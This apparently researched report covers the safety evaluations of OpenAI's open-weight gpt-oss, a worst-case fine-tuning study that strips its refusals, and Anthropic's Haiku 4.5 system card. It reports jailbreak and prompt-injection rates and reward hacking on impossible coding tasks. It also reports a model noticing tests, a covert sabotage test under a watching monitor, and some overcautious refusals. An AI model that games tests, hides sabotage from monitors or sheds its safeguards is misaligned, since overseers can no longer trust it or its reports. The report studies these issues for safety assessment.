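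The gap between gpt-oss and o3 is also clearest on the two troubleshooting tests. On the other two, it is small enough to be noise. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss beat o3 by a point on tacit knowledge, but o3 scores about a point higher in their chart and also ranks first in the model card.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, provided a second set of tests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average across four of SecureBio's automated benchmarks. It scored roughly three to five points higher than a Perplexity search product, apparently built on R1, that served as a stand-in for R1 with web access. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and had people probe it by hand. In that broader assessment, gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and its answers had less depth.

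The study also has a discouraging result about filtering training data, one of the few safeguards that might survive in published weights. Attackers can train away refusals, but they can't as easily restore knowledge that a model never learned. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources, which it hadn't done for o4-mini. The two models have similar general abilities, so gpt-oss should have been worse at biology if the cut had worked, but it wasn't. Wallace and colleagues note one possible upside, that attackers may not gain much by simply adding more biology data.

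### The cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, the researchers used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model had to break into a vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. They also used five simulated networks in which the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. They compared gpt-oss only with o3.

The extra training made little difference here. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. No model completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without help.

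Removing refusals and adding web access, which had helped most in biology, did little for hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web access helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools, and gave up on good ideas too early, problems that have little to do with hacking.

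A better general-purpose agent wouldn't have these weaknesses, so the result is less reassuring about later open models than about gpt-oss. Attackers can also try more than once. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone attacking a live system would risk detection long before making that many attempts, but someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer could keep trying without that risk.

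### The two questions behind the release

OpenAI considered two questions when deciding whether to release gpt-oss. The first was whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High capability means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such evidence, concluded that even OpenAI's own training hadn't brought the model to High capability in either area.

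This answer mattered because OpenAI can't maintain the safeguards that a High model needs once the weights are public. OpenAI relied heavily on a comparison with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall, so OpenAI reasoned that gpt-oss should be below High too.

That inference is sound within limits, but o3 was not well below the High threshold in biology. A few weeks earlier, in July 2025, OpenAI had decided to treat its ChatGPT Agent as High in that area. If OpenAI had been a little too lenient in assessing o3, its assessment of gpt-oss would have repeated the error.

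The second question was whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI said no, because on most of its tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. It asked this only about biology, where gpt-oss was strongest.

Both answers contributed to the decision to publish, though Wallace and colleagues stress that their scores were only one input. Their study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026 with an abstract concluding that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

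### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR later wrote that OpenAI had shown it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. METR and the other reviewers also met the researchers to ask questions. The review covered the plan and a trial run on o4-mini. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' advice into account.

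METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and several concerned ProtocolQA. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI used before this study, but not on ProtocolQA. A flaw in that test could have changed the verdict on o3, and therefore the verdict on gpt-oss.

An earlier version of ProtocolQA had a flaw that made the models look better than they were, so OpenAI fixed it and tested all the models again. It also trained gpt-oss on material closer to what ProtocolQA measures, as METR had asked, which made the worst case more realistic. After the outside feedback, it added TroubleshootingBench. o3 falls short of the experts on that test too, so OpenAI's argument no longer depends on ProtocolQA alone.

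OpenAI also clarified what kind of attacker it had in mind and separated failures due to refusals from failures due to lack of ability. It counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight in its own table, possibly because it considered one urgent recommendation only partly addressed.

OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from the three reviewers. It rejected a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, which was made on the grounds that the test doesn't capture real lab problems very well. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap. It also declined to rerun every test with the model making several attempts and picking the best, because it expected little improvement.

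OpenAI wanted METR to make only suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also didn't look at attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which other people could misuse.

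OpenAI's threshold for High capability remained unclear. METR had asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria, including which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it uses a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't reveal them or explain how it had chosen them.

OpenAI compares scores on the tacit knowledge test with two expert baselines. The first is 80%, the score of the answers experts chose most often, and the second is 63%, the score of an individual expert at the 80th percentile. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 75.7%, below the first baseline but well above the second. An outsider can check OpenAI's scores but not whether they add up to "below High".

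METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but it did make one substantive edit. Its discussion of the missing criteria originally mentioned differences between the draft it saw and the published paper. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove this. Readers therefore can't tell what OpenAI changed on this point, which METR found the least satisfactory.

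### How far the marginal-risk argument goes

OpenAI's second answer is a marginal-risk argument, the idea that publishing a model does little harm if attackers can already download something about as useful. The argument has considerable merit. Keeping gpt-oss private wouldn't have removed R1 or Kimi K2 from anyone's computer. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss an advantage in the comparison by training only that model for biology and not giving the three Chinese models web access. With the same training and web access, they would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less.

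How harmful gpt-oss looked depended on when OpenAI compared it with other models. At first OpenAI compared it mainly with R1-0528. Moonshot and Alibaba released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking during the testing, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. On tacit knowledge, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 7.0 points higher than R1-0528 but only 1.1 points higher than Kimi K2. The release therefore looked less harmful once a rival had published a stronger model, although gpt-oss itself had not become safer.

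Even with the new rivals included, answering "no" was partly a judgment. On TroubleshootingBench, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7% and the released version, without the extra training, scored 23.0%. The best Chinese model scored 18.4%, and Wallace and colleagues found both leads over it statistically significant. Models were also least likely to benefit on this test from having seen the answers online. OpenAI can fairly say that other open models came close on most tests, but not on hands-on troubleshooting, where all the models were weakest and an improvement might matter most to a novice.

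The researchers admit that test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, almost six times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and needs several high-end chips. A model that does about as well on a single chip makes the same knowledge available to more people and is cheaper to train for something harmful. OpenAI's measure would not count such a model as an advance.

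A bigger problem arises when developers use the argument repeatedly. Suppose everyone agrees that a new open model is acceptable if it scores no more than five points above the best existing one. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, so six releases that each gained five points would pass the expert baseline of 54%. Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution marginal, though none could have justified the whole increase in a single release. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could push abilities to High or Critical levels without any clear jump, and said that developers should therefore consider absolute risk as well.

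OpenAI did consider this in its first question, which kept the argument from being circular in 2025. As long as gpt-oss was below High in absolute terms, its exact comparison with Kimi K2 mattered less. But the answer to that question can also become outdated, because the study estimated a worst case for one kind of attacker at one time. An attacker in 2027 can train the same gpt-oss with better methods, better data and cheaper chips than OpenAI had in the summer of 2025. If the estimate becomes too low, OpenAI can't undo the release.

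Other models have since passed some of the limits that made gpt-oss look safe. SecureBio reports on its public dashboard of test scores that frontier models now outperform human experts on biosecurity tasks and are still improving. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. They thought safe releases would then need new techniques, such as ways to stop people from training a model for certain tasks.

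OpenAI already treats its cheapest current model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as High. If it wanted to publish the weights of a similar model, the answer to the first question would be yes even before an attacker modified the model, and OpenAI could only argue that the marginal risk was small. The framework's exception for what rivals release leaves room for that argument, so a Chinese lab that published a High model without comparable safeguards could make it easier for OpenAI to publish one too.

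## What happened to gpt-oss after release

Since August 2025, anyone has been able to run gpt-oss without an OpenAI account. OpenAI can't monitor copies on other people's machines, recall them, fix them remotely or stop someone from using them by banning an account. When OpenAI corrects a hosted model, every customer gets the new version automatically. If it published a corrected gpt-oss, each person running the old one would have to hear about it, download it and choose to switch, and someone who liked the flaw would keep the old version.

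### One request in three places

If someone asks ChatGPT for step-by-step help growing a dangerous virus, the model's own training will usually lead it to refuse. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two additional layers of classifiers for biology. Small, fast classifiers, tuned to miss as little as possible, flag text related to biology. A slower reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then reviews the flagged text and sorts the model's output into detailed categories, which help determine how the system responds.

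OpenAI can change Safety Reasoner's rules faster than it can retrain a classifier. It often launches a model with strict rules, then adjusts them as it learns how people use the model. For some launches in 2025, this kind of review accounted for as much as 16% of total compute. If a user keeps trying to break the rules, OpenAI can also close their account.

Now suppose the same person sends the request to gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from many developers. The refusals that OpenAI trained into gpt-oss still apply, but any other safeguards depend on Amazon and whoever built the application. Amazon says only that Bedrock "might implement" automated detection of violations of Amazon's rules or the model developer's, and it suggests that customers add their own input filters. According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Bedrock doesn't store or log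 prompts and outputs for Amazon's own Nova models. If it treats gpt-oss the same way, customers get more privacy, but Amazon will struggle to spot someone who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. Amazon can still cut off a customer it catches. Other hosts may do more or less than Amazon to prevent misuse, and an attacker can look for the one that does the least.

When someone runs gpt-oss on their own computer, the only remaining safeguard is the model's refusals, and the user can remove those too. People already share modified versions without them. OpenAI has a usage policy for the model but no way to find out who breaks it on a private computer.

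### How the published model does in tests

OpenAI said at launch that gpt-oss refused harmful requests about as well as the hosted o4-mini, but two models can perform equally well and still both fail often. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses the original gpt-oss models as its baseline and reports their scores on the harder set of realistic, many-turn conversations. When users wanted help with non-violent crime, gpt-oss-120b avoided an unsafe answer only 69.2% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 65.6%. The smaller model, the one that runs on a good laptop, did worse in eight of the eleven categories. The gap was widest for sexual content involving minors, where the smaller model scored 86.6% and the larger one 96.7%.

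OpenAI made this set difficult on purpose, so the models should fail less often in ordinary use. But the same failure rate has different consequences for the two models, because a classifier could still stop an unsafe answer from o4-mini in ChatGPT, while one from gpt-oss running on a laptop reaches the user.

The jailbreak scores look much better. On StrongReject, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers between 97.9% and 99.3% of the time, depending on the category, and gpt-oss-20b between 96.0% and 98.2%. The test covers only known jailbreaks, though, and attackers can look for new ones, as outside researchers did soon after the release. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) probed gpt-oss-20b for weaknesses, and cites ways around its safeguards that users had posted on Reddit, X and LessWrong by late September 2025. US government testers have also compared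 gpt-oss with Chinese models.

A public jailbreak does more lasting damage to gpt-oss than to a hosted model. OpenAI can respond to a jailbreak of ChatGPT by adding a filter or training the model further. For gpt-oss, OpenAI notes that developers can fine-tune the models to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. A bank with a good engineering team might do this, but someone running gpt-oss to misuse it won't.

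The models also make many factual errors. OpenAI tested them without web access on about four thousand short factual questions (SimpleQA) and a set of questions about people (PersonQA).

| Share of questions, in % | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: right | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 78.2 | 91.4 |
| PersonQA: right | 29.8 | 15.5 |
| PersonQA: wrong | 49.1 | 53.2 |

The remainder are presumably questions the model declined to answer. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b got roughly 270 questions right and 3,660 wrong, and declined to answer fewer than 100. The low share of right answers isn't surprising, because the questions are hard and a small model can't store many obscure facts. Its tendency to guess is more of a problem, especially since some people choose gpt-oss to work offline. A host that connects the model to a search tool should get much better results.

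### gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier anyone can run

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of gpt-oss models that it had trained further to classify text. These models could replace part of the missing protection. Each takes a policy written by the developer and a text to judge under that policy, and produces a verdict along with its reasoning.

A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that its developers have labeled safe or unsafe, without being given the policy itself. If the rules change, the developers have to train it again, whereas with gpt-oss-safeguard they can edit the policy instead. OpenAI's examples include a gaming forum flagging posts about cheating and a review site flagging reviews that look fake. A company hosting gpt-oss could also write a policy about growing viruses and use gpt-oss-safeguard to check every request and answer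 against it.

OpenAI tested how well this works on three sets of examples. In the hardest set, the model had to judge each text under several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The other two columns give F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of the texts it flags that are harmful.

| Scores in % | All policies right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
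|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The scoring is strict, so a score of 46.3% is better than it sounds. A model that judged each of five independent policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time. Comparing the rows is more informative than looking at one score alone. The extra training improved gpt-oss a lot on the hardest test, enough for it to score slightly higher than the much more expensive GPT-5 Thinking.

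OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, an organization that builds open safety tools. OpenAI describes the model as an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, its internal tool, which scored about six points higher on the hardest test. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* is therefore a bit generous in presenting the model as a core component of OpenAI's own safety system, now open to everyone.

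An outside paper, *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b against several kinds of jailbreak. The model did better than LlamaGuard, Meta's open classifier, but worse than the paper's own method, which trains a model to draft an answer and check it before replying. Researchers tend to get the best performance from methods they designed, so the second comparison may favor the paper's method.

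So a willing host can restore a decent version of one layer, the classifier that checks requests and answers. The host still has to write the policy, pay for the computing, and decide what happens when the classifier finds a violation. OpenAI says developers decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions. The cost could put off many hosts, because the classifier may be as large as the model it is checking. OpenAI admits that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and hard to run on all of a platform's content, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. OpenAI uses small classifiers to reduce how much content its internal model, Safety Reasoner, has to check, and a host would need to build something similar.

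Attackers might also target the classifier. When users tried to trick gpt-oss-safeguard-20b into saying a forbidden phrase, it resisted 51.2% of the time, even less often than the original gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI considers this result less important because it doesn't recommend the model for chat. But a classifier also reads what attackers write, including text meant to manipulate it. OpenAI ran the test in a chat setting, so the result doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed during classification. A host ought to test this before relying on the model's classifications.

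OpenAI did not repeat its malicious fine-tuning for the gpt-oss-safeguard models. It argued that the earlier worst-case study still applied, because the new models are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss and the fine-tuning included no additional biology or cybersecurity data. This is sensible, since an attacker seeking a dangerous model would gain little by starting from one trained to label forum posts when the original is free. But the argument shares the study's weaknesses, including its assumption about how well an attacker in 2025 could train a model. OpenAI also ran its ordinary safety tests on the new models in chat, a use it advises against, because it knew it couldn't stop people from using them that way.

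### Did gpt-oss hold users?

Download counts would be a poor measure of whether gpt-oss keeps users, even if it had more downloads than Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. One download can serve a company with thousands of employees or sit unused on a hobbyist's disk, and automated systems may download the same file many times. Use through hosting companies measures demand better, but it leaves out everyone who runs the model privately. Neither measure would show whether developers who start with gpt-oss later pay for GPT-6, which would have to happen for the release to keep users for OpenAI.

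The indirect evidence from late 2026 isn't encouraging for gpt-oss. When Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026, it compared Ergo with seven other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The comparison included closed OpenAI models but not gpt-oss. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, said that "there really isn't a competitive, viable U.S. based open weights model", according to Gupta in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*. Wood was promoting Amazon's alternative, but his claim would have been odd if businesses still saw gpt-oss as a serious alternative to Kimi.

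OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a successor to gpt-oss by early December 2026. The releases it listed between September 22 and November 4 included GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but no new open-weight language model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* still used gpt-oss-120b, by then a year old, to demonstrate the company's new chip. That is weak evidence about a successor, but it points to a use for gpt-oss unrelated to keeping customers, since anyone can run the same model on another chip and compare the results.

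Developers who chose gpt-oss in 2025 because it was good and American could find better open models in 2026, and OpenAI had no newer one to offer. They could switch easily because they already ran the model on their own or rented machines.

Businesses do want open-weight models. Gupta cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 42% of businesses ran them in production, mostly for routine and sensitive work. Some of these businesses can't send their data to a hosted model, so a cheap one like Luna wouldn't win them. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) notes that the US government may restrict Chinese AI companies, which could help American suppliers with these customers.

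### Amazon's Ergo and Google's Gemma

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them at a time, according to *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026). That makes it more than nine times the size of gpt-oss-120b, with about eleven times the computation per token. AWS charges $1/$3 and says the price "isn't a promotion". *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes the launch as Amazon's entry into the race to sell businesses far cheaper AI.

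Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beats Kimi K3.1 Pro on the company's internal software engineering test, by 65.4% to 58.6%, and costs about 10% less per task. Kimi, a Chinese model, wins on most of the public tests in the same comparison, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 63.3% to 46.2%, so a customer who cares only about ability would still pick it.

Amazon has a better commercial reason than OpenAI to give a model away, because it rents out the computers that run it. But users don't have to run the model on Amazon's computers. Two days after the release, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers. The cheapest, InferenceNet, charged $0.90/$2.70, a tenth less than Amazon.

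Amazon's license is stricter than the Apache license OpenAI chose. It comes with an acceptable use policy, and a company that wants to sell access to Ergo needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. Amazon presumably added this requirement to stop rival clouds from profiting too easily, but it could also use the agreements to make large hosts monitor for abuse. That would recover a little of the control that open release gives up, though not over small hosts or private users.

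Ergo's size may limit private misuse more than its license does. The smallest official file is 626 GB, and the smallest server in Amazon's guides has eight data-center chips. Gupta prices such a server at $400,000 to $500,000. Attackers can rent one, but few will run Ergo at home, though they can run gpt-oss-20b there.

Amazon's comparison table at Ergo's launch covers coding, science and professional work, but has no safety scores. This is weak evidence about how Amazon tested the model, since labs often report safety separately. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* commits it to making sure its frontier models don't expose abilities that could create severe risks in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; and automated AI research. Amazon markets Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model", so the framework should apply to it. Amazon tested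 an earlier model, Nova 2.0 Lite, against the framework's thresholds in all three areas.

But passing such tests as released isn't enough for an open model. As with gpt-oss, a safety report on Ergo would need to show what the model can do without its refusals and after further training by a capable attacker. gpt-oss failed OpenAI's hacking tests largely because it was a poor agent. Ergo is a stronger coding agent, so the cybersecurity half of this testing matters more for Ergo than it did for gpt-oss in 2025.

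Google has published open-weight models, the Gemma family, for longer than either company. Gemma models are smaller than Google's flagships, so Google's safety policy makes checking most of them against the thresholds optional. Google's earlier reports on Gemma relied on refusal rates, which Wallace and colleagues criticized. Although gpt-oss has fallen behind, OpenAI's study of it therefore remains a useful standard for judging Ergo and new versions of Gemma.

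### Better open models, or just more of them?

The case for releases like gpt-oss starts from the fact that open models exist anyway. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company will run some open model. If it picks gpt-oss, it gets published refusal rates, a documented worst case and a free classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, to put in front of the model. The classifier works on text from any model, so it can help even if the hospital prefers Qwen. Open weights also let outsiders test a model without its developer's permission, and a detailed public study puts some pressure on the next developer to publish one.

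None of this restrains a determined attacker. Someone who plans to remove a model's refusals doesn't care how good they were, and will choose a model for its abilities and how easy it is to run. gpt-oss gave such a person one more option, and a convenient one because it runs on a single chip. OpenAI's tests may show that gpt-oss adds little danger, but they don't provide any oversight of the people who use it.

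The effect of gpt-oss on safeguards depends largely on which models its users would otherwise have chosen. If 100 companies adopted it, and 70 of them would otherwise have run a less carefully tested open model while 30 would have paid for a hosted one, the 70 would get somewhat better protection, but the 30 would lose the provider's monitoring unless they or their host rebuilt it. Nobody knows the real proportions. It's somewhat reassuring that OpenAI has a commercial reason, as well as a safety one, to want gpt-oss to take users from Qwen and Kimi rather than from its own paid models.

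However, as gpt-oss falls behind, fewer companies will choose it over the latest Kimi, so it will protect fewer people. Attackers will still have access to copies of it, and their training methods keep improving. A lab that wants open-model users to stay with a tested American model has to keep publishing better models, and each new one is harder to call safe than the one before.

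## Claude Haiku 4.5: a fuller safety report and a lower safeguard level

Anthropic's small models, called Haiku, run only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so the company can still change or withdraw them after release. In October 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5 with a 39-page system card, far more than OpenAI had published about GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1. In the announcement, Anthropic called the model its safest yet by one measure, but said it would have weaker protections against weapons misuse than the company's larger models.

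### Prices from Haiku 3 to Haiku 5.5

Until 2026, each new Haiku cost more than the last. Anthropic originally planned to charge the same for Haiku 3.5 as for Haiku 3, but two weeks after announcing the model it quadrupled the price, citing an "increase in intelligence", according to Tech.co's *Anthropic’s New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already* (2024). A month later it cut the price by 20% (Willison, *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*). It priced Haiku 4.5 at $1/$5, the same as Haiku 3.5 before the cut.

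| Model | Date of price | List price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3 | March 2024 | $0.25/$1.25 |
| Haiku 3.5 | November 2024 | $1/$5 |
| Haiku 3.5 after the cut | December 2024 | $0.80/$4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | $1/$5 |
| Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | October 2026 | $0.10/$0.50 |
| Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | October 2026 | $0.50/$2.50 |

Haiku 4.5 was too expensive to compete well with the cheapest rivals. It cost four times as much as Haiku 3, which was still on sale (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*), and about twice what DeepSeek had charged for R1 at the start of the year. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was also cheaper. The Decoder saw Haiku 4.5 as filling a new middle tier.

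Anthropic mostly compared Haiku 4.5's price with those of its own models. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* advertised about the same coding performance as Sonnet 4, a leading model five months earlier, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. Anthropic also suggested having Sonnet 4.5 plan a job and several copies of Haiku 4.5 carry out the parts. That could keep a customer who found Sonnet too expensive to use for every task, but someone looking for the lowest price would have gone elsewhere.

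Haiku 5.5, which replaced Haiku 4.5 on October 7, 2026, looks much more like an attempt to compete on price. For shorter prompts, it costs the same as GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had launched two weeks earlier. Anthropic also reported higher scores than Luna's on all six tests for which both models had scores, according to Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model*.

The saving is a little smaller than the list price implies, because Haiku 5.5 divides text into more tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* puts the increase at about 30%, so the same short text costs about 87% less than before instead of 90% less. A prompt that counted as 80,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5 would count as about 104,000 and be charged at the higher price, so its input would cost 5.2 cents, compared with 8 cents on the old model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, thought Luna was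 a much better deal for prompts this long, since its price doesn't rise until 272,000 tokens.

### Refusals and hidden instructions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 reports that the model responded safely to 99.4% of clearly harmful requests, about the same as Sonnet 4.5 (99.3%) and slightly more often than Opus 4.1 (98.8%). The older Haiku 3.5 scored 99.7% on this test, but it also refused 4.3% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as parents' questions about common warning signs of radicalization. Haiku 4.5 refused only 0.02% of the harmless requests.

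It was also better at noticing when a conversation gradually became dangerous. Anthropic simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on subjects such as biological weapons and romance scams. Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed no more than 5% of the time in any area. But Haiku 4.5 was sometimes too willing to assume that a question was academic. When Anthropic asked how to make the smallpox virus from scratch, Haiku 4.5 gave a long list of caveats and then a theoretical outline, whereas Haiku 3.5 refused. Anthropic judged the outline far too vague to be harmful, but said it was working to make the model refuse more consistently.

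Haiku 4.5 refused malicious requests less reliably when it could use coding tools. Anthropic gave it 49 such requests in Claude Code, its coding product, including requests for malware and hidden monitoring software. Without added instructions, the model refused 69% of them, about as many as Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt and to the tool that reads files, the model refused 99%. Those instructions are part of Claude Code, so developers who build their own coding agent on Haiku 4.5 have to write similar ones. The model was also more cautious than necessary, helping with 88% of sensitive but permitted security requests, compared with 100% for Sonnet 4.5.

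Anthropic tested how well Haiku 4.5 resisted prompt injection, in which files or websites contain malicious instructions, while operating a computer. Without extra protection, it resisted 72.2% of the attacks, fewer than the more expensive Sonnet 4.5 (78.0%). With a classifier to detect attacks, it resisted 92.4%, more than Sonnet 4.5 with the same kind of protection (82.6%). Haiku 4.5 also had some of the best scores among 25 model variants on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

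These results looked less impressive a year later. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that on a newer benchmark from Gray Swan and government testers, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, compared with 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. In another test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models. On coding tasks, 58% of its attempts succeeded against Haiku 4.5 and less than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5. The second test probably overstates the newer model's advantage, because the attacker had practiced on its predecessors. Still, a developer who chose Haiku 4.5 for its good 2025 scores would have overestimated its resistance to later attacks.

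### Passing tests by shortcuts

Reward hacking means satisfying the literal requirements of a task without doing what the task was for. Suppose a programmer asks for code that sorts any list, and tests it on three sample lists. A model can pass by writing code that recognizes those three lists and returns their sorted versions, but fails on any other list.

Anthropic measured this with two tests. The first used coding problems on which earlier Claude models had often cheated. The second used impossible problems, where the right response was to say so and stop. Anthropic ran the impossible problems once with minimal instructions and once with a prompt that told the model not to write code just to fit the tests, and to report any unreasonable task.

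| Share of tasks with cheating, in % | Cheating-prone problems | Impossible problems | Impossible problems, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 30 | 23 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 53 | 20 |
| Opus 4.1 | 14 | 80 | 45 |
| Haiku 3.5 | 60 | 33 | 5 |

Anthropic found that, averaged over all its tests, Haiku 4.5 cheated about as often as Sonnet 4.5 and half as often as Haiku 3.5. But Haiku 4.5 still cheated on 23% of the impossible problems when told not to, so developers can't count on a clear instruction to prevent it. The same instruction cut Sonnet 4.5's rate on those problems by more than half and almost stopped Haiku 3.5 from cheating.

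### How Anthropic found its "safest model yet"

In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that Haiku 4.5 had a "statistically significantly lower overall rate of misaligned behaviors" than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The system card shows the scores behind this claim in a chart but doesn't give the numbers in the text. It describes Haiku 4.5 as slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 and much better than Haiku 3.5.

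The scores come from an automated audit, in which one AI model tests another:

1. An auditor model, in this case Sonnet 4.5, sets up a scenario. It can write the system prompt, play the user, and give Haiku 4.5 imaginary tools with made-up results.
2. The auditor talks to Haiku 4.5 and tries to draw out bad behavior. If one approach fails, it can rewind the conversation and try another.
3. Sonnet 4.5 then grades each transcript from 0 to 100 on 18 measures, such as deceiving users, helping terrorists, flattering people and resisting shutdown or replacement.
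4. Anthropic averages the grades over all 830 transcripts and compares the averages with those of other models.

The audit covers far more situations than a few people could test by hand, and it can adapt to what the model does. But its averages include scenarios unrelated to the behavior in question, so Anthropic warns that the absolute scores mean little and only comparisons are useful. Averages can also obscure rare but serious behavior. If a model scored 100, the worst grade, in four of the 830 transcripts and a perfect 0 in the rest, its average would be about 0.5. Sonnet 4.5 was also the auditor, the grader and one of the models in the comparison, so any blind spot it shares with Haiku 4.5 could affect the whole audit.

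Anthropic was more worried that Haiku 4.5 often noticed it was being tested. The model clearly voiced some suspicion of being tested in 9% of the transcripts (about 75). It did so somewhat more often than Sonnet 4.5 and more than three times as often as Opus 4.1, even though Anthropic had filtered out unrealistic scenarios. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, and it may suspect one without writing that down.

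Anthropic was more cautious about the comparison in the system card than in the launch post. It wrote in the card that Haiku 4.5 was probably a slight improvement on Sonnet 4.5, but that it couldn't claim this with confidence because of the test awareness. Both statements can be true, because a statistically significant difference is unlikely to come from chance alone but can still come from a flaw in the test. If Haiku 4.5 behaved better partly because it recognized more of the scenarios as tests, running thousands more of them would make the result more precise without correcting that bias.

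Another set of scenarios tempts a model to blackmail someone, let someone die, or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 behaved well nearly every time, but it so often wrote that the situation looked like a test that Anthropic decided not to report the full results or treat them as evidence of safety.

With Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had also looked for hidden problems by studying the model's internal activity. It skipped this for Haiku 4.5 to save the work for its most capable models. Anthropic did run other tests on Haiku 4.5, but its argument that serious hidden problems were very unlikely rested partly on Sonnet 4.5, a similar but larger model that had done well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

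The evidence was better on whether Haiku 4.5 could misbehave undetected. In a sabotage test, Anthropic told the model to do an ordinary task and secretly complete a harmful one, such as sending extra money to an unlisted recipient, while another model watched. When Haiku 4.5 reasoned in writing first, its reasoning usually revealed the sabotage. Without written reasoning, it occasionally succeeded, but less often than other recent Claude models.

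### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

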